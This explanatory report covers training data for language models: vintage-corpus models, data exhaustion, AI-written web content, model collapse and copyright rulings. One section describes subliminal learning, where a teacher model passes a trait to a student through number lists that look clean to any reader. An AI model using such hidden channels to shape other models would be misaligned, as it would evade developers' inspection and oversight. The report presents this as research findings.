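### Two models with earlier limits

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, almost 98% of them from books in Harvard's library. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a smaller model, GPT-1900, on text from before 1900. Luo and colleagues gave TypewriterLM, GPT-1900, talkie and two web-trained models the same two multiple-choice tests. One has easy school science questions, and in the other the model chooses the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Guessing would score about 25% on either test.

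| Model | Text up to | Weights | School science | Everyday scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 37% | 32% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43% | 36% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 56% | 50% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 51% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77% | 66% |

GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, does nearly as well as talkie with about an eighth as many weights. A model trained on old text appears to need many more weights to reach similar ability.

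But part of the deficit arises because the tests are in modern English. Luo and colleagues chose everyday scenes that would have made sense before 1800, such as cooking and fishing, and had Claude rewrite about 2,000 of them in period prose. "Baking cookies", for instance, might become baking biscuits at the hearth. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%. talkie stayed at about 52%, so Qwen's lead over it shrank from 15 points to less than two. Claude may have garbled some questions, making them harder for every model. Still, the result suggests that a web-trained model's common sense is partly familiarity with how people write now.

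### Two centuries at once

When a user asked talkie about the year 2026, it predicted a Europe with a billion inhabitants, railways across the continent and steamships that take ten days from London to New York. It also predicted that a second world war was unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. However, its answer included a warning about "smouldering animosities", with China and Japan as a possible flashpoint.

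The steamships in talkie's prediction for 2026 are odd even for 1930, because they are slower than the fastest ships of that time. The German liner Bremen had crossed the Atlantic in under five days in 1929. This is probably because a corpus ending in 1930 consists mostly of earlier writing. TypewriterLM's definitions also mix periods. It defines a train as cars behind a locomotive, but a coach as a vehicle drawn by two horses. A vintage model's cutoff date is the latest time its output could reflect, and much of that output may reflect writing from 50 or 100 years earlier.

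### Does an old corpus give a model old values?

In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) turned 12 moral questions from old opinion surveys into unfinished sentences. One, based on a 1936 question, was about a wife who takes paid work although her husband earns enough for both of them. talkie and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed each sentence and gave a reason, and they took opposite sides on ten of the 12. talkie described spanking a child who misbehaves as "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse", and marriage between people of different races as "unsuccessful".

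The researchers deliberately chose contested subjects, so ten out of 12 doesn't show how much the two models differ on morality in general. Besides having a different corpus, GPT-5.5 is far more capable and had very different post-training. In 94 of 300 early attempts it commented on the question instead of taking a side, so the team had to restrict it to two possible verdicts. Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that talkie's web-trained twin would be a better comparison.

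talkie's answers also don't show what people in 1930 believed. Eight of the questions came from Gallup polls, and talkie's answers matched the majority view in the earliest available poll on five of them, but those polls began only in 1936, after talkie's corpus ends. The corpus over-represents people who could write, publish and have their work preserved. When the questions were repeated, talkie's answers on euthanasia and physical punishment were split.

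Still, fewer weights or cruder training probably wouldn't by themselves make a model express disapproval of interracial marriage. In the same study, 121 people talked to talkie's post-trained version, which also showed old values. Several of them pointed out that its answers endorsed equality in the abstract but judged particular groups differently. Much 19th-century writing contains the same contradiction.

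The evidence on values is therefore fairly good, though it would be stronger with the twin. A model takes many of its moral assumptions from the period of its corpus, and post-training that isn't aimed at those assumptions can leave them in place. An AGI trained on today's web would probably start with today's assumptions, including some that people a century from now may find as shocking as we find talkie's. Its developers would have trouble spotting these because they would share most of them.

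### How later facts get in

Later text is hard to keep out of an old corpus. A library may record the wrong date for a book, or a 1925 book may include a preface from a 1960 edition. The talkie team built a classifier to detect anachronistic phrases and removed the documents it flagged, but some later text remained. When a user asked who was president in 1936, talkie's answer named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws. The 13-billion-weight version can also produce some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Yet the same model's output described such a war as unlikely, so an answer that seems to show no knowledge of later events is poor evidence that a vintage model's corpus is free of later text.

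Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to their source. Libraries often catalogue a journal or series under the year it began, and the team's filter relied on that date. The model learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 from a report on American mineral resources, part of a series that started in 1882. An early version could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because the journal of the House of Representatives dates from 1789.

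The team also measured leakage by asking several vintage models about 1,744 historical events. A model recalled an event if its answer gave the right year and a correct detail that was not in the question. No model recalled more than 0.1% of the events after its date limit, but the post-trained talkie recalled only 34.5% of the events before its limit, and TypewriterLM at most 6.2%. A model that fails to recall most of the events its corpus is meant to cover would rarely recall a fact from one stray document, so the test must miss many leaks, and it can't detect leaked values at all.

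Larger models will probably make the problem worse, because they retain more from rare documents and require more training text, which is harder to check.

### Scanning errors and modern teachers

Nobody published digitally in 1930, so every word of talkie's corpus comes from a scan. Levine and colleagues measured the effect of transcription quality by training models on different transcriptions of the same old texts. A model trained on the output of conventional scanning software reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer AI transcribers make fewer mistakes, but they sometimes insert modern facts, which a model trained only on old texts shouldn't see. The team is developing its own transcription system for old print.

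Post-training also introduces modern influence, because ready-made example conversations are all modern. The talkie team instead extracted questions and answers from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. It then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the model's answers and trained talkie towards the ones Claude preferred. On a five-point scale, Claude's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4. A final round of training used conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. As a result, talkie's conversational style comes partly from old books and partly from modern chatbots. After reinforcement learning, a smaller version wrote in listicles, the numbered lists common in online articles.

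TypewriterLM's example answers were more restricted than GPT-1900's, which a modern model wrote freely. Each TypewriterLM answer could use only words from a particular old passage, plus a short list of common words such as "the". Claude wrote the first 1,000 questions to go with these answers, and a version of TypewriterLM fine-tuned on them wrote the rest. The restriction probably made TypewriterLM's answers somewhat worse. When another AI compared the models' answers, TypewriterLM's two post-trained versions beat GPT-1900 only 42% and 46.5% of the time, although GPT-1900 is less than half the size.

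These faults matter less for values than for discovery. Leaked modern text and a modern judge should both make a vintage model's values look more like ours, so Yakura and colleagues, if anything, underestimated the difference. Tests of discovery can err in either direction, because leaked text can give a model the answer and scanning errors can make it miss something it would otherwise have discovered.

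### The Einstein test

The Einstein test measures whether an AI can repeat a historic discovery using only what scientists knew beforehand. In its published form, a committee of experts chooses the breakthrough and assembles all the knowledge that preceded it. The testers describe the unsolved problems of the period without hinting at the answer. Experts then supply the result of any experiment the system requests, if it was feasible at the time. The system passes if its theory is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better. The rules don't yet specify how many discoveries a system must repeat or how long it may take.

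Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, has proposed testing for AGI by training a model on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it finds general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. He suggested this at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthrough?").

Einstein's 1907 insight about gravity and acceleration was in print by 1911. A model trained on texts up to that year, including German physics journals, would therefore start from the premise that Zahavy considers out of reach for language models, and would have only the later work left to do. A test of Zahavy's claim would need a corpus that ends before 1907.

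Hla's attempt used an early enough cutoff date. He described phenomena that physicists could already observe, such as light knocking electrons out of metal, and hoped that the model would arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity. One answer said that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 idea of light quanta. Even this answer is ambiguous, because Newton had argued that light consists of particles, and a corpus from before 1900 would repeat this often. In most cases the model failed, and Hla reports that it usually imitated the wording of old physics without grasping how the phenomena were related. For general relativity, he also gave it the thought experiment about a lift, which supplies much of the insight needed.

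This is the only direct attempt with published results at running the Einstein test on a vintage model. Hassabis's version can't be run on talkie, because talkie's corpus covers the 15 years after Einstein finished. Levine and colleagues suggest later targets, including Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines and the patents for a helicopter and the photocopier, but they don't report trying any. They did measure the probability talkie assigns to short descriptions of nearly 5,000 events from before and after 1930. The probability fell for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This is weak evidence about foresight, because unfamiliar names and words would produce the same pattern. ARIA's invented worlds avoid leaked history altogether, but they test whether a model can discover rules, not new concepts.

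Scoring needs care as well. A researcher who reads 1,000 vague answers while knowing the right one will probably find something that resembles it. A numerical prediction is harder to reach by luck. In 1911 Einstein calculated how far the sun's gravity bends starlight that passes its edge, and the finished theory doubled the angle:

$$\delta_{1911} = \frac{2GM}{c^2R} \approx 0.87'' \qquad \delta_{1915} = \frac{4GM}{c^2R} \approx 1.75''$$

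Here *M* and *R* are the sun's mass and radius, *G* is the gravitational constant, *c* is the speed of light, and ″ stands for arcseconds (3,600 to a degree). A model that repeated the 1911 paper would give the smaller angle, so a model that derived the larger one from its own equations would have gone beyond that paper.

### How large would a useful test have to be?

Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that language models can make Einstein's kind of leap. If a small model would succeed only 1% of the time even when the leap is possible, its failure lowers that estimate to 49.7%. The failure of a strong model that would succeed half the time lowers it to 33%. The strong model's success would be nearly conclusive with a clean corpus, but if leaked text would let a model that can't make the leap succeed 20% of the time, success raises the estimate only to 71%. Hla's result falls in the small-model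 case, so it is almost no evidence about what a leading system could do.

Levine and colleagues planned to release a model at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in the summer of 2026. There was no sign of it by early December, and the project's list of models, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, contains only the base version, the post-trained version and the web-trained twin, all with 13 billion weights. The team estimates that it could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. talkie was trained on 20 tokens per weight. At that ratio, a trillion tokens would suit a model with 50 billion weights, which would take about 15 times as much computing to train as talkie did.

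That is probably still too weak, since the original ChatGPT often failed at university mathematics. Much stronger models produced the 2026 mathematical proofs, and leading systems train on tens of trillions of tokens. A trillion tokens and 50 billion weights are better seen as the minimum for a first serious attempt than as enough for a fair test. It is unclear whether several trillion tokens of legible text survive from before 1907. Reinforcement learning might make up for some of the missing text, because developers can generate checkable problems in mechanics and calculus without revealing later knowledge, though they would have to keep modern definitions out of the checking software's library.

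Which texts a corpus includes may matter as much as how many. Papers from the Royal Society, Britain's science academy, make up 0.13% of TypewriterLM's corpus. Einstein relied on work in German, and on the mathematics of curved spaces that Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita set out in French in 1900. A corpus of English texts would leave out much of this, and ordinary scanning software garbles equations. A useful corpus would need physics and mathematics journals from several countries, with the formulas transcribed correctly.

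Before a model is tested on whether it can discover relativity, it should be able to solve university physics exam problems from the period of its training texts and rediscover some smaller results that its developers removed from the corpus. This would be a better requirement than a minimum number of parameters. If a model could do both and its output still never cast doubt on Newton's account of gravity, Zahavy's argument would look much stronger.

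## What changes when the training data are written by AI?

Human writing will probably make up a shrinking share of what an AGI learns from. Developers' demand for text has grown much faster than the supply of human writing, and AI can produce as much text as anyone will pay for. Developers also collect AI text by accident, because people post so much of it on the web.

### How much human text is left?

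Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, made the best-known forecast of when developers would run out of human-written text. In the first version, *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues warned that high-quality text could run out as soon as 2026, according to The Week's *All-powerful, ever-pervasive AI is running out of internet*. Villalobos and colleagues revised the forecast in 2024.

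The revision starts with Google's index, which the team estimated at about 250 billion pages averaging 7,000 bytes of text each, or roughly 440 trillion tokens at four bytes per token. After allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, the team estimated 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. It judged 10% to 40% of this text good enough for training and counted repeated passes over the same text as worth three to five times a single pass. These adjustments gave an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens.

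In 2024 the largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens, and they had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Four more years of that growth would exhaust the stock:

$$10\ \text{trillion} \times 2.4^4 \approx 330\ \text{trillion}$$

The central forecast was therefore 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032. That period has begun, and the disclosed totals are still well below the stock of 300 trillion tokens. Qwen 3's 36 trillion tokens in 2025 were ahead of the trend but were only about an eighth of the stock. The leading American companies don't publish their totals, so they may be closer to the limit.

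*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes a data shortage that has already begun to affect the largest training runs. It cites a prediction that the next generation of models will need about 100 times as much computing and ten times as much data, and estimates that the available web text would cover only a tenth of the data needed. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), earlier experiments found that up to four passes over the same text are almost as good as new text, after which the gains shrink quickly. Epoch estimates that images could add the equivalent of 300 trillion tokens and video 1,350 trillion. Developers can also have AI write more text.

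### How much of the web is AI-written?

Three recent counts of AI writing on the web differ widely, partly because they cover different pages. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran a detector on random samples of English pages for the Pew Research Center. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, examined 5.1 million pages in all languages. The marketing firm Graphite looked only at new articles, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

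| Count | Pages | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages published since ChatGPT's release | Over a third |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Graphite | New English articles since early 2025 | About half |

The gap between 10% and 24% is harder to explain than the others. Both teams used the same detector, but Visokay and colleagues added a second one for English, corrected for the detectors' errors and left out pages with very little text. They also found that AI text was more common in English than in other languages, so language doesn't explain the gap.

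The total share of pages containing AI text has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 a year in the previous two years. This is compatible with Graphite's finding that AI's share of new articles has stayed level, because new pages keep adding to the old ones. AI text is least common on the sites that other important sites link to most, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, where it appears on 11.6% of pages. On the least connected sites, including those of many small businesses, it appears on 27.5%.

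A corpus may contain more or less AI text than the web does, depending on how developers filter it. A filter that favours well-connected sites would remove some AI text. But Olmo 3's quality classifier was trained on examples that included chatbot conversations, and a classifier trained that way might score AI-written pages higher than clumsier human ones.

### Model collapse

Suppose a phrase appears in one of every 1,000 documents, and a model learns this frequency exactly. The model then writes 1,000 new documents. The probability that none of them contains the phrase is

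$$(1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

A second model that learns only from those documents has no evidence that the phrase exists, so it could restore it only by chance. If the phrase survives, it may appear once, twice or more often, and the second model learns the new frequency. The frequency can rise or fall by chance in each generation, but once it reaches zero it stays there. If every model learns only from 1,000 documents written by the previous one, the phrase has a 53% chance of disappearing within two generations, 73% within five and 84% within ten. A phrase in half of the documents would easily outlast it.

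Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues call this process model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). A model loses rare material in the early stage. By the late stage, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually has much less variety. Real corpora hold billions of documents, so a phrase found in one of every 1,000 would be safe for a very long time. An obscure fact or an expression in a small language is at risk because it may appear only a few times in the whole corpus.

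Sampling is one cause. Another is that a network may fit its data badly, and a third is that developers often have models choose likely words, which discards unusual text even when the models have learned it. Shumailov and colleagues did this in their experiment with OPT-125m, a small model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement for the whole dataset, fine-tuned the next model on the replacement, and so on.

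They measured the result with perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average prediction loss. A perplexity of 34 means a model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. The model fine-tuned on the human articles scored 34 on unseen articles. Later models, whose training sets contained no human articles, did 20 to 28 points worse. When the team mixed in a random 10% of the original articles at every generation, the decline was minor.

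### What if developers keep the human data?

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object that much of the research assumes developers will discard existing web data before training their next model, which is unlikely. They also found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, so researchers could look at the same graph and disagree about whether a model had collapsed.

A simple case shows how much it helps to keep old data. Suppose that each model learns only one number, such as the average height in a population, from a fixed number of measurements. The first estimate has some expected squared error, *V*. If each new model learns only from measurements that the previous one made up, every generation adds another *V*, and after ten generations the error is 10*V*. If developers add each new batch to a growing pool instead, the *k*th batch is only 1/*k* of the pool.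 It therefore shifts the average by only 1/*k* of its own error, which adds *V*/*k*² to the total:

$$V\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \cdots\right) = \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,V \approx 1.64\,V$$

The error never exceeds 1.64*V*, no matter how many generations follow. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) is named after this limit and extends the result to other kinds of model. It finds that collapse is avoidable even though the human share of the pool falls to a tenth after ten generations and eventually approaches zero.

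This protection depends on training on the whole pool. *Collapse or Thrive* describes experiments in which models trained on all the data remained stable, but models trained on a fixed-size sample of the growing pool slowly got worse. A developer with a fixed computing budget faces the same risk unless it favours human text when choosing its sample.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) concludes, more pessimistically, that collapse generally persists in a mixture of human and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. Part of this dispute is about definitions. An error that stays 64% too high forever counts as collapse if the term covers any lasting damage, but not if it means errors that grow without limit.

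King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) reports that a single data point from the outside world may be enough to prevent collapse. The result is less hopeful than it sounds. ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste whose researchers took part, cautions that the models in the study differ from realistic neural networks.

On the evidence, a general breakdown of future models is unlikely as long as developers keep their human data, but rare material is less secure. If AI-written documents leave out the phrase from the earlier example and outnumber human ones nine to one, its frequency falls from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, even if developers keep every human document. Schaeffer and colleagues think fears of collapse are overblown, but they regard this loss as a real threat.

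### Ignoring what a model already knows

Changing the loss may slow collapse. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *FORTIFAI*, noticed that a model gives higher probabilities to text it wrote itself than to unfamiliar text. They therefore had the training program ignore every token that the model already predicts with a probability *p* above 0.9:

$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases} -\ln p & \text{if } p \le 0.9 \\ 0 & \text{if } p > 0.9 \end{cases}$$

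Parker (2026), in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs*, reports that the study has since appeared in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence*. The team tested the method over six rounds on models with about a billion weights. In each round, the latest model rewrote all the earlier training text and the team added a new batch of human text, so the human share fell from 100% to about 15%.

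Models trained with the new loss tolerated 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapse as those trained with the ordinary loss, though the paper's conclusion gives the improvement as 1.7 times. The 2.3 figure comes from a test of facts in the first batch, where guessing would score 50% and anything below 75% counted as failure. A model trained with the ordinary loss failed between the first and second rewriting, while one trained with the new loss lasted for three rewritings. After five rounds on Wikipedia text, a Llama model's average score on three tests was 61.1% with the new loss and 59.4% without it, so the method mostly delays the damage rather than preventing it.

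*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) tested the same loss in a different setting. The researchers had a small Qwen model answer 3,000 questions, fine-tuned it on its own answers, and repeated this five times. With the ordinary loss, its accuracy on a separate test hardly changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%, but it became more confident. Accuracy on the fifth of its answers it was most confident in fell from 86.7% to 80.0%. The new loss kept the model's overall confidence steady but did not make it much better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

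Most of the extra confidence came from training on each answer twice, and the rest from a setting that stopped the model from choosing unlikely words. When Sumit and colleagues removed both, the variety of the model's answers stayed level for five rounds. This was a single run, but the result agrees with the mathematics. If a model samples exactly from its own probabilities and trains once on the result, the training does not, on average, push those probabilities in any direction.

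### Do models converge on the same answers?

Variety can also disappear across models from different companies. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 26,000 real requests with many possible good answers and gave 100 of them to more than 70 models, which answered each request 50 times. A program turned every answer into a vector and scored each pair for similarity, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

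When a model answered the same request 50 times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a phone case, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the words "Elevate your iPhone with our". When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most of the metaphors compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

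A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues re-examined these findings in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). The original study used pairs of answers to unrelated requests as its baseline, and such answers have almost nothing in common. Answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ, and 20% to 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two or three times as often, so some real convergence remains.

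In the new team's test of 15 models, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river, but the rest included comparisons to pickpockets, glaciers and calligraphers. Time was also one of the least varied of 12 topics, and changing the prompt reliably produced more variety. Neither team asked people for metaphors, and human writers might also have overused "time is a river", which is an old cliché.

Jiang and colleagues mention synthetic data and shared sources as possible causes of the similarity between models, but nobody has separated their effects. Whatever the cause, this similarity makes rare material harder to preserve. If five companies' models all write about rivers, a developer that mixes their text gets less variety than it would from five models that wrote about different subjects.

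### Traits hidden in numbers

AI-written data can carry a trait that no reader would find in it. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, which they called subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, and had it continue lists of random numbers. A filter removed everything except the numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on these lists and asked for its favourite animal. The student often named the teacher's favourite. The effect appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in a Qwen model, but not when the teacher and student came from different base models.

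A likely explanation is that the same weights influence several unrelated choices. The instruction to love wolves slightly changes which numbers the teacher generates. When training adjusts a student's nearly identical weights so that it generates similar numbers, its choice of animal also changes.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 10,000 number lists and found that the effect is fragile. Before fine-tuning, a Qwen model named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers. Afterwards it did so in up to 50.4%, but only when the test began with the same standard introduction as the training examples ("You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud"). With no introduction, the figure was at most 13.1%.

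The effect also depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small addition to a model's weights and leaving the weights themselves unchanged. When Nief and colleagues adjusted all the weights instead, the effect disappeared. Companies adjust all the weights in pretraining, so this result is somewhat reassuring about large corpora of AI text. It is less reassuring about later fine-tuning, where a developer often trains a model on the output of a closely related model and keeps the same introduction throughout. Inspecting the examples would not help, because they contain no visible sign of the effect.

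### Synthetic data made on purpose

Experiments on model collapse mostly train models on their own unchecked output. Developers who make synthetic data add something that raw output lacks, such as a human source or a test of whether an answer is right.

To teach reasoning, developers often train a model on AI-written solutions that have passed a check. The benefit depends on the checker. If a model solves a mathematics problem 30% of the time, and the checker accepts all of the right attempts and 5% of the wrong ones, the share of good solutions in the training set is

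$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.05} \approx 90\%$$

When a checker filters AI-written training data, later rounds of training can teach the model the errors that the checker misses. Sumit and colleagues cite work by Yi and colleagues in which using an outside checker brought early gains, but these levelled off or reversed unless the checker was perfectly reliable. When Sumit and colleagues trained a model on its own most confident answers, with no outside checker, it became even more overconfident.

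The most common method at large scale is to reword existing pages, as the Olmo team did with its mathematical web pages. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes the 20-trillion-token corpus for Trinity Large, a model from the American company Arcee. A contractor generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for the corpus, including about 6.5 trillion tokens of rephrased web pages. If all of this text was included, AI wrote roughly two-fifths of the corpus, but most of the content originally came from people.

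*It's All Training* (2026) goes further and uses only SYNTH, a corpus of AI-written text based on 50,000 Wikipedia articles. A model with 600 million weights could answer questions after this training alone. The same model trained on web pages gave no valid answers until after post-training, and even then it did worse. When asked about people and things outside the 50,000 articles, a larger SYNTH model declined to answer 67% of the time, compared with 7% for a web-trained one. Web pages seldom show anyone admitting ignorance, so this habit must come from the design of the synthetic text. These models are small, and the narrow choice of articles limits what they know.

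### Whom would an AGI inherit from?

An AGI trained mostly on AI text would still get most of its facts indirectly from people, as the SYNTH models did from Wikipedia's volunteers, although the model that writes the text determines which facts are left out. An AGI may depend less on people and earlier models where a checker or an experiment can show whether an answer is right, as when a system learns from the results of its own actions.

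A model that rewords a page chooses the tone, the examples and the emphasis, so it can change the manner and values that another model learns from that page. Developers already use this influence when they add synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs to training data, but it could also be unintended. The reward-model experiments found that Llama leans towards freedom and Gemma towards love, so a corpus reworded by Llama might also lean towards freedom. Researchers could test this by having both models rewrite the same million human pages, training one of two identical networks on each version, and asking each network to name the greatest thing ever. Any difference between the networks would come from the rewriting or from chance, and repeated runs would rule out chance.

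Few companies make models good enough to write trillions of tokens, and many later systems may therefore be trained on the output of the same few models. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a South Korean model, says that the model's new synthetic data came partly from stronger open models made elsewhere. Even the vintage model talkie learned some of its conversational behavior from Claude. Sharing a source matters most for mistakes, because models trained on the same model's output may all repeat its errors.

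Text from assistants also contains a narrower range of characters than human writing does. A web corpus includes liars, cranks, saints and bored teenagers, but one written mainly by post-trained assistants would show many of these people only as a polite assistant describes them. If the persona selection model is right, training on such a corpus would strongly incline a new system to be helpful before post-training began. The system would also have less direct evidence of how people think when they disagree with the assistant.

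## Which data may developers use?

AI-written training data still derives from text that people wrote, and those people or their publishers usually own the copyright. Whether a developer may use such text depends on four questions that people often confuse. The first is whether the developer obtained the text lawfully, for example by buying a novel rather than downloading it from a pirate site. The second is whether copyright law lets the developer copy the text into a corpus. The third is whether the finished model outputs passages close enough to the original to infringe copyright. The fourth is whether the text describes living people, as web pages often do, because privacy law may then restrict its use no matter who owns the copyright.

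A company can win on one of these points and lose on another. In 2025 Anthropic persuaded a judge that training on books was legal, then agreed to pay $1.5 billion because it had downloaded pirated copies.

### The four fair use factors

The United States has no statute on copyright in AI training. Developers rely on fair use, a defence that excuses some unauthorised copying. Under Section 107 of the Copyright Act, judges must consider the purpose of the use (including whether it is commercial), the nature of the copied work, the amount taken, and the effect on the work's market or value. Judges weigh the four factors together, and purpose and market effect usually decide the case.

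A use is transformative if it gives the material a new purpose or character, which counts strongly in the copier's favour. The Supreme Court narrowed the idea in 2023. Andy Warhol had made a portrait of the musician Prince from a photograph, and Warhol's foundation licensed it to a magazine. The court held that this use of the portrait served much the same purpose as the photograph, which magazines could also license, so the new style wasn't enough.

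The table shows how judges weighed the factors in two cases about books and one about summaries of court opinions.

| Factor | Bartz v. Anthropic (training) | Kadrey v. Meta | Thomson Reuters v. Ross (appeal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Favours fair use | Favours fair use | Against |
| Nature of the work | Against | Against | Slightly favours fair use |
| Amount taken | Favours fair use | Favours fair use | Against |
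| Market effect | Favours fair use | Favours fair use, for lack of evidence | Against |

### Two rulings on books

Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated books. It later bought millions of printed ones, cut off their bindings and scanned them. Writers sued the company, and *Novel Ruling Offers Framework for ‘Fair Use’ of Copyrighted Material* (Winters and Mechling, 2025) reports that in June 2025 the trial judge, William Alsup, called training a language model "quintessentially transformative". Alsup also accepted the scanning, because Anthropic had paid for each book and only replaced paper with a file. But he refused to excuse the pirated copies, which Anthropic had kept as a permanent library. The writers had not alleged that Claude's answers copied their books, so Alsup did not rule on that question.

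US law lets courts award $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The case against Anthropic covered about 480,000 books, so the company faced damages of between $360 million and $72 billion. It settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,100 a book before legal fees. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the settlement was approved in July 2026 and calls it a benchmark for training on unlicensed material. The settlement is better evidence of what piracy can cost, because Anthropic had already won on the question of training itself. The agreement covers past conduct and gives the company no licence for future books.

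Two days after Alsup's ruling, another judge in the same district, Vince Chhabria, decided a suit by 13 authors against Meta, which had also used pirated books. Chhabria considered the downloads together with the training they were for, and found fair use. He did not decide a separate claim that Meta had shared pirated files while downloading them.

Chhabria nevertheless thought that training on copyrighted books without permission would often be illegal. His main concern was market dilution. A model trained on thousands of romance novels could help people produce many more, and a novelist might lose sales even if none of the new books contained a sentence copied from hers. Meta won because the plaintiffs had offered almost no evidence of such losses.

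Alsup had rejected this kind of argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would create competition for authors. Chhabria replied that teaching children is nothing like building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works. The disagreement is partly about what copyright is for. It has traditionally protected an author's words without shielding the author from rivals who learned from them. But judges must consider market harm under the fourth factor, and no earlier technology could cause such harm on this scale.

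Both judges rejected another argument, that authors had lost the fees they could have charged for training licences. The argument is circular, because a copyright owner can always claim to have lost a fee for the use in dispute.

### The first appeals court ruling

On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled for Thomson Reuters against Ross Intelligence, a legal research startup. It was the first American appeals court to decide a copyright case over AI training, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Ross had closed in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit.

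Ross's search engine answered lawyers' questions with passages from about ten million court opinions, which nobody owns. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train it. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages graded as great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers based thousands of the questions on headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal database. A headnote is an editor's short summary of one legal point in an opinion. The "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

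The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, examined 2,830 of the headnotes and found that no reasonable juror could doubt that 2,243 of them had been copied. The appeal concerned whether copyright protected those headnotes and whether Ross's use of them was fair. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the three-judge panel in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and noted that Ross's system was "not a generative AI", since it only returned existing text.

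Ross argued that the headnotes were too close to the public court opinions to deserve protection. The court disagreed because copyright requires only a little creativity, and the editors had chosen which points to cover, which facts to include and how to describe them. The court left open whether a headnote copied word for word from an opinion would qualify (Brinsa, 2026, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*).

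Ross's better argument was that it used the headnotes only to train its AI and, unlike Westlaw, never showed them to users. The court accepted that this might be a slight difference but focused on the training's purpose. Both companies used the headnotes to help lawyers find relevant law, so the court called Ross's use "minimally transformative at best" (quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*, 2026).

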